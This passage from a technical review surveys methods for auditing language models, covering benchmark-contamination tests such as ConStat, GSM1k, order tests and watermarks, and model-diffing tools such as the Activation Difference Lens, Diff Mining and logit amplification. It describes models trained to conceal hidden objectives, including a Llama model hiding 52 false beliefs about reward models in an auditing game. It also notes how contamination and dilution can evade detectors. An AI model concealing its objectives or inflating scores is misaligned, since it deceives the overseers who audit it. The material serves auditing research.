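This last comparison is the hardest to interpret. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 59% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, which was 39 points higher than expected from its score on another mathematics benchmark. Models can write out their working on GSM8K, but on the other test Phi-2 had to pick an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the excess came from this difference in format, together with Phi-2's small size and reasoning-focused training.

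### Deliberately contaminated models

To validate the test, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on benchmark questions in 70 runs, varying the learning rate, the number of passes and the share of benchmark questions in the data. They discarded nine models whose training ended in a sudden rise in loss. Each remaining model had trained on only half of a benchmark, so the difference between its scores on the two halves showed how much the training had inflated its score.

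With new questions as the comparison, ConStat flagged 98.4% of the 61 remaining models at a p-value below 0.05. The one model it missed had a score inflated by only about 5 points. With rephrased questions, ConStat flagged 89.1% of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. The best of five competing methods, which look for traces of the questions in a model's probabilities or outputs, flagged 70.5% and 84.8%, respectively, even though its threshold had been tuned on questions known to be clean. ConStat's estimates also closely matched the true inflation, accounting for 94% of its variance.

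These percentages are true-positive rates. The threshold produces about one false alarm in every twenty tests of clean models, so anyone who screens many models on many benchmarks needs a stricter one. The deliberately contaminated models had trained on the questions in a final fine-tune, which probably has a larger effect than a few copies among trillions of tokens of web text.

### GSM1k, a new version of an old test

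Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write their new questions, so some answers may be wrong and the questions may suit that model. Human writers avoid the second problem but cost more. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems.

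Zhang and colleagues asked for the same mix of one-step and multi-step problems as in GSM8K, and then discarded some until the answers were of similar size. They checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k.
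- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication, scored about the same on both sets.

In tests between April and July 2024, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both sets. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

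Dekoninck and colleagues objected that the study had no statistical test and that slight differences between the two sets might explain part of the drops. The matching checks can't rule this out, since 14 people are too few to detect a small difference in difficulty. But among models with similar GSM8K scores, some did worse on the new questions and others didn't, which a general difference in difficulty wouldn't explain. The unaffected models serve as informal references. ConStat used different new questions and got a similar result for Mistral 7B, an estimated excess of 8 points on GSM8K.

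A model whose score doesn't drop may still have trained on the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company took special care with the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, whether or not it has trained on the published ones.

A drop doesn't prove that the test questions leaked, either. Zhang and colleagues measured how probable the GSM8K test set was under each model and found that this probability correlated only moderately with the drop (0.36). One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, gave the test questions a high probability but showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained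 on similar problems, or released the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K.

New questions also remain unseen only until they are published. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, after which developers could train on it too. Top models had already passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, which left little room for a measurable excess.

### Reference models that trained on the test too

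ConStat compares the target with other models, so it measures only how much more inflated the target's score is than theirs. Suppose leaked questions had raised every reference's score on the suspect benchmark in the example above by 10 points. Reference C would then score 70% instead of 60%, and Target P's excess would shrink from 14 points to 4, which might be too small to distinguish from chance.

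Dekoninck and colleagues looked for this problem by testing each reference model against the others. Using new questions as the comparison, they found five cases of contamination, with estimated excesses of 3 to 8 points, involving Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and an instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B. They removed Mistral 7B but kept the two Llama models to avoid raising the false-positive rate, although keeping them made the test less sensitive.

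This check finds only models that are more contaminated than the reference models. If every developer trained on the same widely copied web pages, all the models' scores could be inflated by the same amount, and the check would flag none of them. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models or judging whether a new training method works. That is reasonable, but shared contamination would still make estimates of absolute ability, such as the share of school problems a model can solve, too high.

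Leaks of the comparison benchmark cause the opposite error, making a clean model appear contaminated. If the references trained on its questions and the target didn't, the references' comparison scores are too high for their ability. The curve then predicts too low a score for the target on the suspect benchmark. Newly written, unpublished questions prevent this, but existing public benchmarks may not.

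Models whose training data is older than the benchmark are certainly clean references, but they are usually too weak to show what score to expect from a modern model. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B could solve few of the arithmetic problems in either GSM8K or GSM1k, so their similar scores on the two benchmarks are little evidence about models that solve most of the problems.

### Practice on the type of task

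A developer can also raise a model's score without using any benchmark questions, by training it on the same type of task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Many developers mix question-and-answer examples into the main training data or choose the data that gives the best benchmark results. But if one model has had more of this training than another, the difference in their scores may reflect the training rather than general ability.

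Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. To compare models that had used the same amount of computing power, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N$$

Here $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $c$ is the level of $\log C$ at which models start to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

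To give every model the same practice before the test, they fine-tuned all 56 on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models had no statistically significant lead on either test. The older models had improved much more, many of them from the level of guessing. On GSM8K, a model's rank changed by 7.7 places on average.

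Leaked MMLU questions could also have given the newer models a lead, so the researchers changed the format of the tests. ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks with four possible answers, are usually scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. The lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it by the probability of each answer instead. Memorised answers should help in both formats, so practice with multiple-choice questions is the better explanation for the lead.

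They also tested the remedy on models whose extra training they controlled. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies gained a lead over the originals similar to that of the newer models. The lead vanished when the copies and the originals then received the same further fine-tuning.

The evidence is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K, because practice with multiple-choice questions probably adds little of the knowledge that MMLU tests, and changing the format alone removed the lead. For GSM8K, training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches both mathematics and the style of the test, so equal scores afterwards don't show that the models were equally good at mathematics before that training.

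Practice can distort a ConStat result, depending on the comparison benchmark. Practice raises scores on new questions in the same format about as much as on the published ones, so its effect largely cancels. With a differently designed test, such as the one used for Phi-2, practice can look like contamination.

The remedy needs suitable practice data, and the result can depend on which data is used. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. The model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset.

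They replaced the practice data with the benchmark's own questions, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model first practised on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answered each benchmark question many times and was rewarded for answers that matched its most common one, so this stage needed no answer key. Using a different first question changed accuracy by less than one point.

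Wang and Heckel applied this method to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and several published fine-tunes of it. In the reported scores, the fine-tunes scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than their base model. After all the models were given the same practice, this lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of a much stronger model kept some advantage.

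To check that the practice hadn't merely fitted the models to the test questions, Wang and Heckel had them practise on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. The models' accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. However, this check can't detect an earlier leak, because if the base model's main training had included the whole benchmark, practice might help it produce memorised answers on both halves.

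### Reasoning models after reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out their working at length before answering, and many developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the detection of leaked questions. They trained models on half of the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, then tested whether ten detectors could distinguish these questions from the other half.

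Before reinforcement learning, a version of the likelihood ratio attack had an average AUC of 0.89, and three simple tests based on token probabilities averaged 0.73. After reinforcement learning on other questions, these figures fell to 0.80 and about 0.58. With more of this training, the simple tests fell to nearly 0.5.

Before reinforcement learning, the contaminated model averaged 47.2% on the six benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a model trained without the leaked questions. After both models went through the same reinforcement learning, the averages were 45.6% and 40.5%. The contaminated model's advantage had shrunk from about 9 points to about 5, but the simple tests now provided little evidence that the leaked questions had caused it.

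In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated models that were already good at reasoning. Average scores rose by between 3 and 12 points, but most detectors did little better than guessing. The contaminated models had also become more confident on the half of the questions they hadn't trained on. This spillover removes the difference that the detectors rely on.

A negative result from such detectors is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated. The traces in OLMo 2 survived post-training better, but in that case the reference model had gone through the same post-training.

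ConStat was not among the ten detectors. It may be less affected, because it measures the inflated score. But if training on leaked questions also helps with unseen questions of the same kind, that part of the gain raises the comparison score too, so ConStat doesn't count it as excess. Dekoninck and colleagues' definition of contamination excludes gains that carry over to new questions, but someone who wants to know whether the developer broke the rules would include them.

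### Comparing a benchmark's order with shuffled versions

Some tests avoid having to choose reference models by using a random feature of the benchmark itself. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions. If the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions before publication, a model that never trained on the file should assign the published order a higher probability than other orders only by chance. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

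The auditor divides the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block $i$, the auditor computes the log-likelihood of the published order and subtracts the average over many shuffled orders:

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order})$$

If the model is clean, these differences should average about zero. A standard statistical test gives the chance that a clean model would produce an average as high as the observed one. Question difficulty cancels out because both sides contain the same questions, and the effect of practice on similar tasks cancels out too.

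Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets in varying numbers of copies. The test found no significant evidence for any of the three sets that appeared only once. For the sets with ten or more copies, the p-values were below one in a billion. In another experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four copies.

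They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest sign was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, which they call borderline given how many tests they ran.

The method assumes that the benchmark's published order is random, but often nobody knows whether it is. Numbered questions or neighbouring duplicates can make the original order more probable even under a model that never trained on the benchmark. Oren and colleagues used reference models to check this assumption, not to provide the baseline. They ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers, and GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The test flagged at least one of these models on 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, so the researchers excluded those files.

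*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks at a significance level of 0.001 and found contamination in every model tested except base Gemma. This exception is some evidence that natural ordering in the benchmarks did not cause the positive results, since it would probably have produced one for base Gemma too.

### Watermarked benchmarks

A benchmark's creators can also plant a random pattern in its wording before they publish it. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase each question. At each position, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determined a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the model was more likely to choose tokens from it. In one example, 73% of the tokens in the rephrased question were green.

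To test a model, the creators run the published questions through it and count how often its most probable token at each position is on that position's green list. A clean model's predictions should be green about half the time, but a contaminated model may predict green tokens more often because it has learned the bias toward them. For example, if 5,155 of 10,000 distinct predictions were green, the excess would be 3.1 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.001.

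Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, with different numbers of copies of three watermarked benchmarks. The test gave a p-value of 0.001 when contamination had raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by 5 points, and values near 0.5 for clean models. They mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is clean, which also depends on how common contamination is.

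Rephrasing barely changed most models' scores, although one small model's score rose from 38% to 42% on a sample of MMLU. Its score rose similarly when the questions were rephrased without a watermark. The test needs access to the model's predictions for each token, so the developer of a closed model would have to run it. It also doesn't work for benchmarks already in circulation without a watermark.

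Watermarks and order tests are used to detect the published text in the training data, while ConStat estimates how much a score is inflated, so their results can differ. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the order test gave a p-value of 0.51, while ConStat estimated an excess of 8 points. The model may have trained on too few copies for the order test to detect, on shuffled or reworded questions, or only on similar problems. The scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

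## Finding the subject of a narrow fine-tune from activations and outputs

In all the tests so far, the auditor started with a suspected influence, such as a document, a person's writing or a benchmark. Someone who receives a fine-tuned model from another developer often has no specific suspicion and wants to know what the fine-tuning taught the model. Standard evaluations help only partly, because people write them to measure risks they have already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out. If the auditor also has the base model, they can compare the two models to see what changed.

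Here the auditor wants to find the subject of the fine-tuning data, which is a confound in membership tests. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that after a model is fine-tuned on a single subject, traces of that subject appear in activation differences even when the model reads unrelated text.

### The Activation Difference Lens

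A model's activations at one layer form a vector for each token, a list of a thousand or more numbers. The fine-tuned model and its base have the same layers, so an auditor can subtract one model's vector from the other's. The Activation Difference Lens works like this:

1. Take 10,000 ordinary web texts and run the first five tokens of each through both models.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's.
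3. Average these differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each average into words with two tools, the logit lens and Patchscope.
5. Add an average back into the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

If $h_j$ is the activation at position $j$, the averaged difference is

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average over texts of } \left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

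Changes that depend on the particular text tend to cancel in this average, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model makes regardless of the text.

The *logit lens* skips the model's later layers and applies its final step, which converts vectors into logits, directly to a vector from the middle layer. It then lists the tokens with the highest logits.

*Patchscope* uses the model itself to translate the averaged activation difference into words. The auditor writes a prompt that pairs several words with themselves, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes last. The auditor then replaces the activation at the question mark with the averaged difference, and the model's next-token predictions show which words the difference resembles.

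The example words and the length of the inserted vector both affect the result. Minder and colleagues therefore used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked high in all three. They also had a language model choose which of 30 lengths gave the most coherent set of words.

The last step of the method is *steering*, in which the auditor adds a multiple of the averaged difference to the activation at every token while the model writes. Too large a multiple turns the answers into gibberish, so the researchers searched for the largest one that left at least eight of ten answers coherent.

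The researchers had fine-tuned one of their test models, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with a billion parameters, on synthetic documents with false baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. From the first few tokens of unrelated web texts, Patchscope produced "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote the title "Science in a Glass" and the beginning of a method for baking a cake.

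### Thirty-three models with a known subject

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 *model organisms*, models that someone has deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. They had between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had trained on synthetic documents about one of five false facts, usually 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
- Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also makes a model misbehave on other subjects.
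- Six had learned to play a guessing game without revealing a secret word.
- One had acquired a liking for cats from training on lists of numbers.

People can easily read too much into a list of words, so the researchers had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 interpret it. The agent received the words from both tools and a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 questions, but no hint about the subject. In some runs, it could also send a few prompts to both models to test its ideas. A second agent worked without the lens and received only ordinary answers to the same 20 questions.

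Another language model, given the correct answer, graded the agents' reports from 1 to 5. A score of 2 required naming roughly the right subject. For the false-fact models, a 4 required stating about a quarter of the planted facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
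| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens helped least with the guessing-game models, because they openly talk about the game when asked.

The grades also show that the subject is much easier to find than the details. The agent's report on the cake model described technical culinary instruction and received a 3. A model trained on correct baking advice would probably produce similar words, so an auditor still has to question the model to find out whether the advice is false.

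Subtracting the base model's activations was essential in most cases. With subtraction, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. When the researchers applied the same tools to the fine-tuned model's activations alone, they generally found far fewer relevant tokens.

The reference could also be an earlier model than the immediate parent. Most of these models came from a chat model, which a developer had made from a base model. For the five false facts on two model types, Minder and colleagues used the base model as the reference, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent's grades did not change significantly. By contrast, the membership test for diffusion models lost much of its accuracy when the reference was one training stage away from the right one. Evidently, a strong shift towards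 a single subject can be detected with a worse reference than the faint trace of a single document can.

All 33 models had something unusual to find, so the percentages in the table are true-positive rates. They don't measure how often the agent would report a subject for a model that has none.

### Overfitting, and dilution by ordinary data

Minder and colleagues warn that their method may have succeeded because of how the model organisms were trained. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by becoming biased towards cakes at every token, whatever the text is about. They suspected that the lens was detecting this bias, which is a form of overfitting.

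To test this, they removed the shift while the fine-tuned model was reading. Let $P$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. They replaced that part of each activation with the base model's and left the rest alone:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, so $I - P$ removes the part of a vector that $P$ keeps and leaves the rest. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse on its fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text.

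The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected. For Gemma it rose slightly, but replacing the activation along unrelated directions raised it about as much. Gemma's activations had moved so far from the base model's that almost any replacement raised the loss somewhat, so the test was inconclusive for Gemma.

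Another prediction is that ordinary data should weaken the traces, because a bias towards cakes raises the loss on texts about other subjects. The researchers added web texts to the 40,000 synthetic documents. One web text for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many web texts as documents, steering barely increased the answers' similarity to the training documents.

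Dilution can also weaken what the model learns. The smallest amount of web text removed the traces from a Llama model with a billion parameters, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This effect was much smaller for the Qwen and Gemma models, so dilution can weaken the traces more than it weakens the learning. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training on harmful advice weakened the traces, but the harmful behaviour persisted. The agent with the lens still did better on those models than the agent with 50 prompts and no lens.

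A developer could therefore partly hide a narrow objective by adding unrelated training data, which many developers already do for other reasons. A blank result from the lens is weak evidence that a fine-tune taught nothing unusual.

### Diff Mining

Minder and colleagues also tried the lens at other layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers, but the lens's words became more relevant in later layers, up to the last one, just before the logits. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits instead of their activations. This method requires each model's complete logits but no access to its internals, and the two models must share a tokenizer.

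For each token $v$ in the vocabulary and each piece of text $x$, the auditor computes how much fine-tuning raised the token's logit:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens at a given position, this equals the change in the token's log-probability. It is thus closely related to the reference ratio, but covers every token that could have come next as well as the one that did. The rest of the method is counting:

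1. Run the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts through both models.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how many of these lists each token appears on.
4. Report the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

Here is a version with a vocabulary of five tokens, four positions and lists of two tokens. The numbers are invented changes in logits:

| Text so far | the | rain | cake | oven | code | Two largest rises |
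|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The forecast promised" | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.1 | cake, oven |
| "She parked beside the" | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 | −0.1 | oven, cake |
| "The program printed the" | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.9 | code, cake |
| "On Sunday we saw" | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 | cake, rain |

"Cake" is on all four lists, "oven" on two, "code" and "rain" on one each, and "the" on none. The method reports "cake" and "oven". "Code" rose more than "cake" in the text about a program, but a token has to rise in many different places to get a high count.

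This works even if neither model writes "cake". Suppose that after "The forecast promised" the base model's logits are 6.0 for "rain", 4.0 for "the", 0.5 for "cake", −0.5 for "code" and −1.0 for "oven", and that fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from 0.4% to 1.7%. Both models would usually continue with "rain", so someone who read only a few of their answers would see no difference.

A single list can mix several subjects. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the logit changes into a large table, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and set everything except the largest rises to zero. They then used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones without negative numbers. Here is an exact case with the columns "cake", "oven", "code" and "script":

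$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\4&2&0&0\\0&0&3&3\\2&1&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the last table are the topics, one about baking and one about programming. The table before it gives each topic's strength at each position, and the fourth position has both topics. The auditor has to choose the number of topics.

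Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about code comments. Of the five topics, one contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words about code and a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. So the method also picks up the format of the training data, and the auditor has to recognise which topics matter.

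### Diluted models and planted beliefs

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the lens on versions of a small Qwen model trained on the cake documents mixed with zero to two web texts per document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an agent using its results got better grades.

The advantage may be smaller in general than this comparison suggests. All the models had the same subject, and the researchers used the logit-lens version of the rival method, although Minder and colleagues had got better results with Patchscope. But counting would plausibly work better under dilution, because a token with a small rise at many positions gets a high count, while the same rise may be hard to see in an averaged activation.

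Adding more web text to the fine-tuning data also often made pornographic tokens more prominent, perhaps because the web text contained them or because the earlier chat training had suppressed them. An auditor could mistake this side effect for the purpose of the fine-tune.

Kocher and colleagues' hardest test used a public copy of a model from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers had to uncover a hidden objective. Some of the teams in the original game failed. The model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Reward models are the models that score answers during training. Its makers had then trained it further to conceal these beliefs. One pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of them:

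| Text the models read | Tokens that rose | Related belief |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | "chocolate" | Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| English web pages | "Kotlin" | They dislike a certain feature in code written in the language Kotlin |
| English web pages | "atomic", "aluminum", "sodium" | They like answers that mention an element's atomic number |
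| Texts in several languages | "color", "verde", "gold" | They like Spanish answers that contain a colour |
| School arithmetic problems | "odds", "probability" | They like probabilities written as odds |

"AI" was among the 100 largest rises at about 60% of positions in the English text, which points to the theme the beliefs share.

This is a good start for an audit, but "a third of the beliefs" is a generous count, because the researchers matched the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. Someone without the list would see "chocolate" and "Kotlin" but still have to find out what the model does with them. Some matches, such as "math" and "population", are common words that might have risen for other reasons. The choice of text also mattered, since the colours and the odds appeared only when the models processed something other than English web pages.

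### Amplifying the difference while the model writes

*Logit difference amplification* uses the same subtraction to change what a model writes. Aranguri and McGrath introduced it in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) to find unwanted behaviours that appear too seldom for standard evaluations to catch. At each step, the auditor computes both models' logits and exaggerates the change:

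$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \ell_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The auditor draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. With $\alpha = 0$ the result is the ordinary fine-tuned model. This is what $\alpha = 3$ does after "The forecast promised":

| Token | Base logit | Fine-tuned logit | Amplified logit | Fine-tuned probability | Amplified probability |
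|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 15% | 11% |
| rain | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 83% | 25% |
| cake | 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 1.7% | 62% |
| oven | −1.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| code | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Steering with the lens adds the same vector at every token. Amplification recalculates the difference for each new piece of text, so it can strengthen a behaviour that occurs only in certain situations. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses the amplification formula in reverse to move a protein-design model's outputs away from those of a copy fine-tuned on toxic proteins.

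Diff Mining produces a list of words, while amplification produces whole answers, which can show what the model does with its subject. But amplification requires the auditor to choose $\alpha$, and Kocher and colleagues point out that a relevant token may be so improbable that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only analyses existing text.

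Amplification can also help estimate how often a known failure occurs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a model fine-tuned to write safer code for comparing secret codes. Two thousand samples from either this model or its base usually contained no failures, so they amplified the difference between the two models in the opposite direction, away from the fine-tuned model and past the base, until 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

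From the token probabilities of those 124 samples, they calculated how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the strength of amplification. If this slope is $s$ at strength $a$, the estimated failure rate $P$ at some lower strength $b$ is

$$P(b) \approx P(a)\,e^{(b-a)s}$$

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured directly with far more samples. The formula assumes that the slope stays the same back to the real model, which nobody can check without measuring the rate directly. Pernice and Aranguri had earlier fitted a line through several amplified measurements in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026). Both methods need someone to specify the failure in advance, so they are useful only once an auditor knows what to look for.

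### What these results say about ordinary post-training

The fine-tuning that turns a base model into a commercial assistant covers thousands of subjects. Minder and colleagues applied the lens to three such cases, comparing chat versions of Qwen and Llama models with their base models. The words and the steered answers revealed little or nothing about chat training. The only possible exception was seven Chinese phrases at one position in Qwen. The researchers couldn't tell whether these meant anything, because they didn't have the training data.

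They also tried three models that other researchers had adapted to describe medical images, food or satellite pictures. This training was broader than the cake documents but narrower than chat training, and it left only faint traces. An agent given only the lens results still scored clearly better than one with 50 prompts and no lens, but it lost this advantage when it could also send five prompts. It often named the right subject at first and then moved away from it, because it could send the models only text and the models' answers to descriptions of images were similar.

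These results are consistent with the overfitting explanation. An average over unrelated texts can reveal only what the fine-tuned model does on nearly all of them, and chat training has no single subject that would appear across all texts. The average should also reveal little about a behaviour that appears only in rare situations, such as in response to a trigger. High scores on narrow model organisms therefore show that the lens can detect a constant shift, but they provide little evidence about whether it would find one unwanted behaviour among the many effects of ordinary post-training.

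The evidence for Diff Mining is slightly better here. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which are typical of such reasoning. The auditing-game model had also received extra training to hide its beliefs. But neither case resembles a subtle change in a commercial assistant, because the reasoning style is conspicuous in everything the first model writes, and the second had trained on many synthetic documents with a common theme.

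*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) likewise says that existing comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual behaviours auditors are looking for. It proposes keeping only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, or amplifying the logit difference during generation. For broad training, separating the change into many features, as crosscoders try to do, may work better than averaging it into one vector.

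Minder and colleagues recommend that people who build model organisms mix in as much unrelated training data as they can while preserving the behaviour they want to study. Methods tested on such models would probably get lower scores, but those scores would be a better guide to how the methods would perform in real audits.

### Asking a language model to describe the differences

An auditor can also have a language model compare the two models' answers, without using logits or activations. This works for commercial models that outsiders can only prompt. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. For each prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two answers. A program grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group in a sentence such as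 "Model A gives shorter answers".

They compared this with a method based on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that translates a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. They ran all the answers through a separate Llama model and used the autoencoder to see which features were active in it. They then based the descriptions on the features whose frequency differed most between the two models' answers.

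Another language model checked the descriptions on 500 new prompts. It recorded how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often it was stronger in the model named in the description. The two methods scored about the same overall on three pairs of models. The simpler method described behaviour in more general terms, while the autoencoder method often described particular words or symbols.

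Both methods showed that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only the simpler method showed that the model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the base model. This may come from the length of the answers in the training data rather than their content. A *control fine-tune*, trained on the same prompts with normal answers of the same length, would help separate the effects of length and content.

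Both methods also found that the preview version of a commercial Gemini model used tables more often than the stable version, in 13.9% of answers compared with 0.7%. The descriptions were less reliable for this pair than for the fine-tuned models, identifying the right version 63% of the time with the simpler method and 72% with the autoencoder.

Neither method detected that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. Both instead found that its answers were shorter and more repetitive, which were side effects of the training. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers showed it, and the fine-tuned model did not show it significantly more often than the base model. No method that uses only the answers could have found it with these prompts. Questions such as what to wear to a wedding did reveal the assumption,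 but an auditor would have to suspect something about gender to ask them.

These results don't show that access to a model's internals is unnecessary. The autoencoder was run on a third model's activations as it read the answers, not on the activations of the two models being compared, so both methods had the same evidence. Kempf and colleagues think that a method with access to the two models' internals might have found the assumption about gender. The agents without the lens in Minder and colleagues' experiment did badly, but they could send at most 50 prompts, and neither study compared the lens with a careful reading of 1,000 pairs of answers.

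*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its own prompts and then checks the differences it finds, which could reduce dependence on a fixed set of questions. An auditor with both models' logits can also run Diff Mining first, as Kocher and colleagues recommend, and use the words it produces to decide what to ask.

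## Features wrongly credited to chat training in Gemma 2

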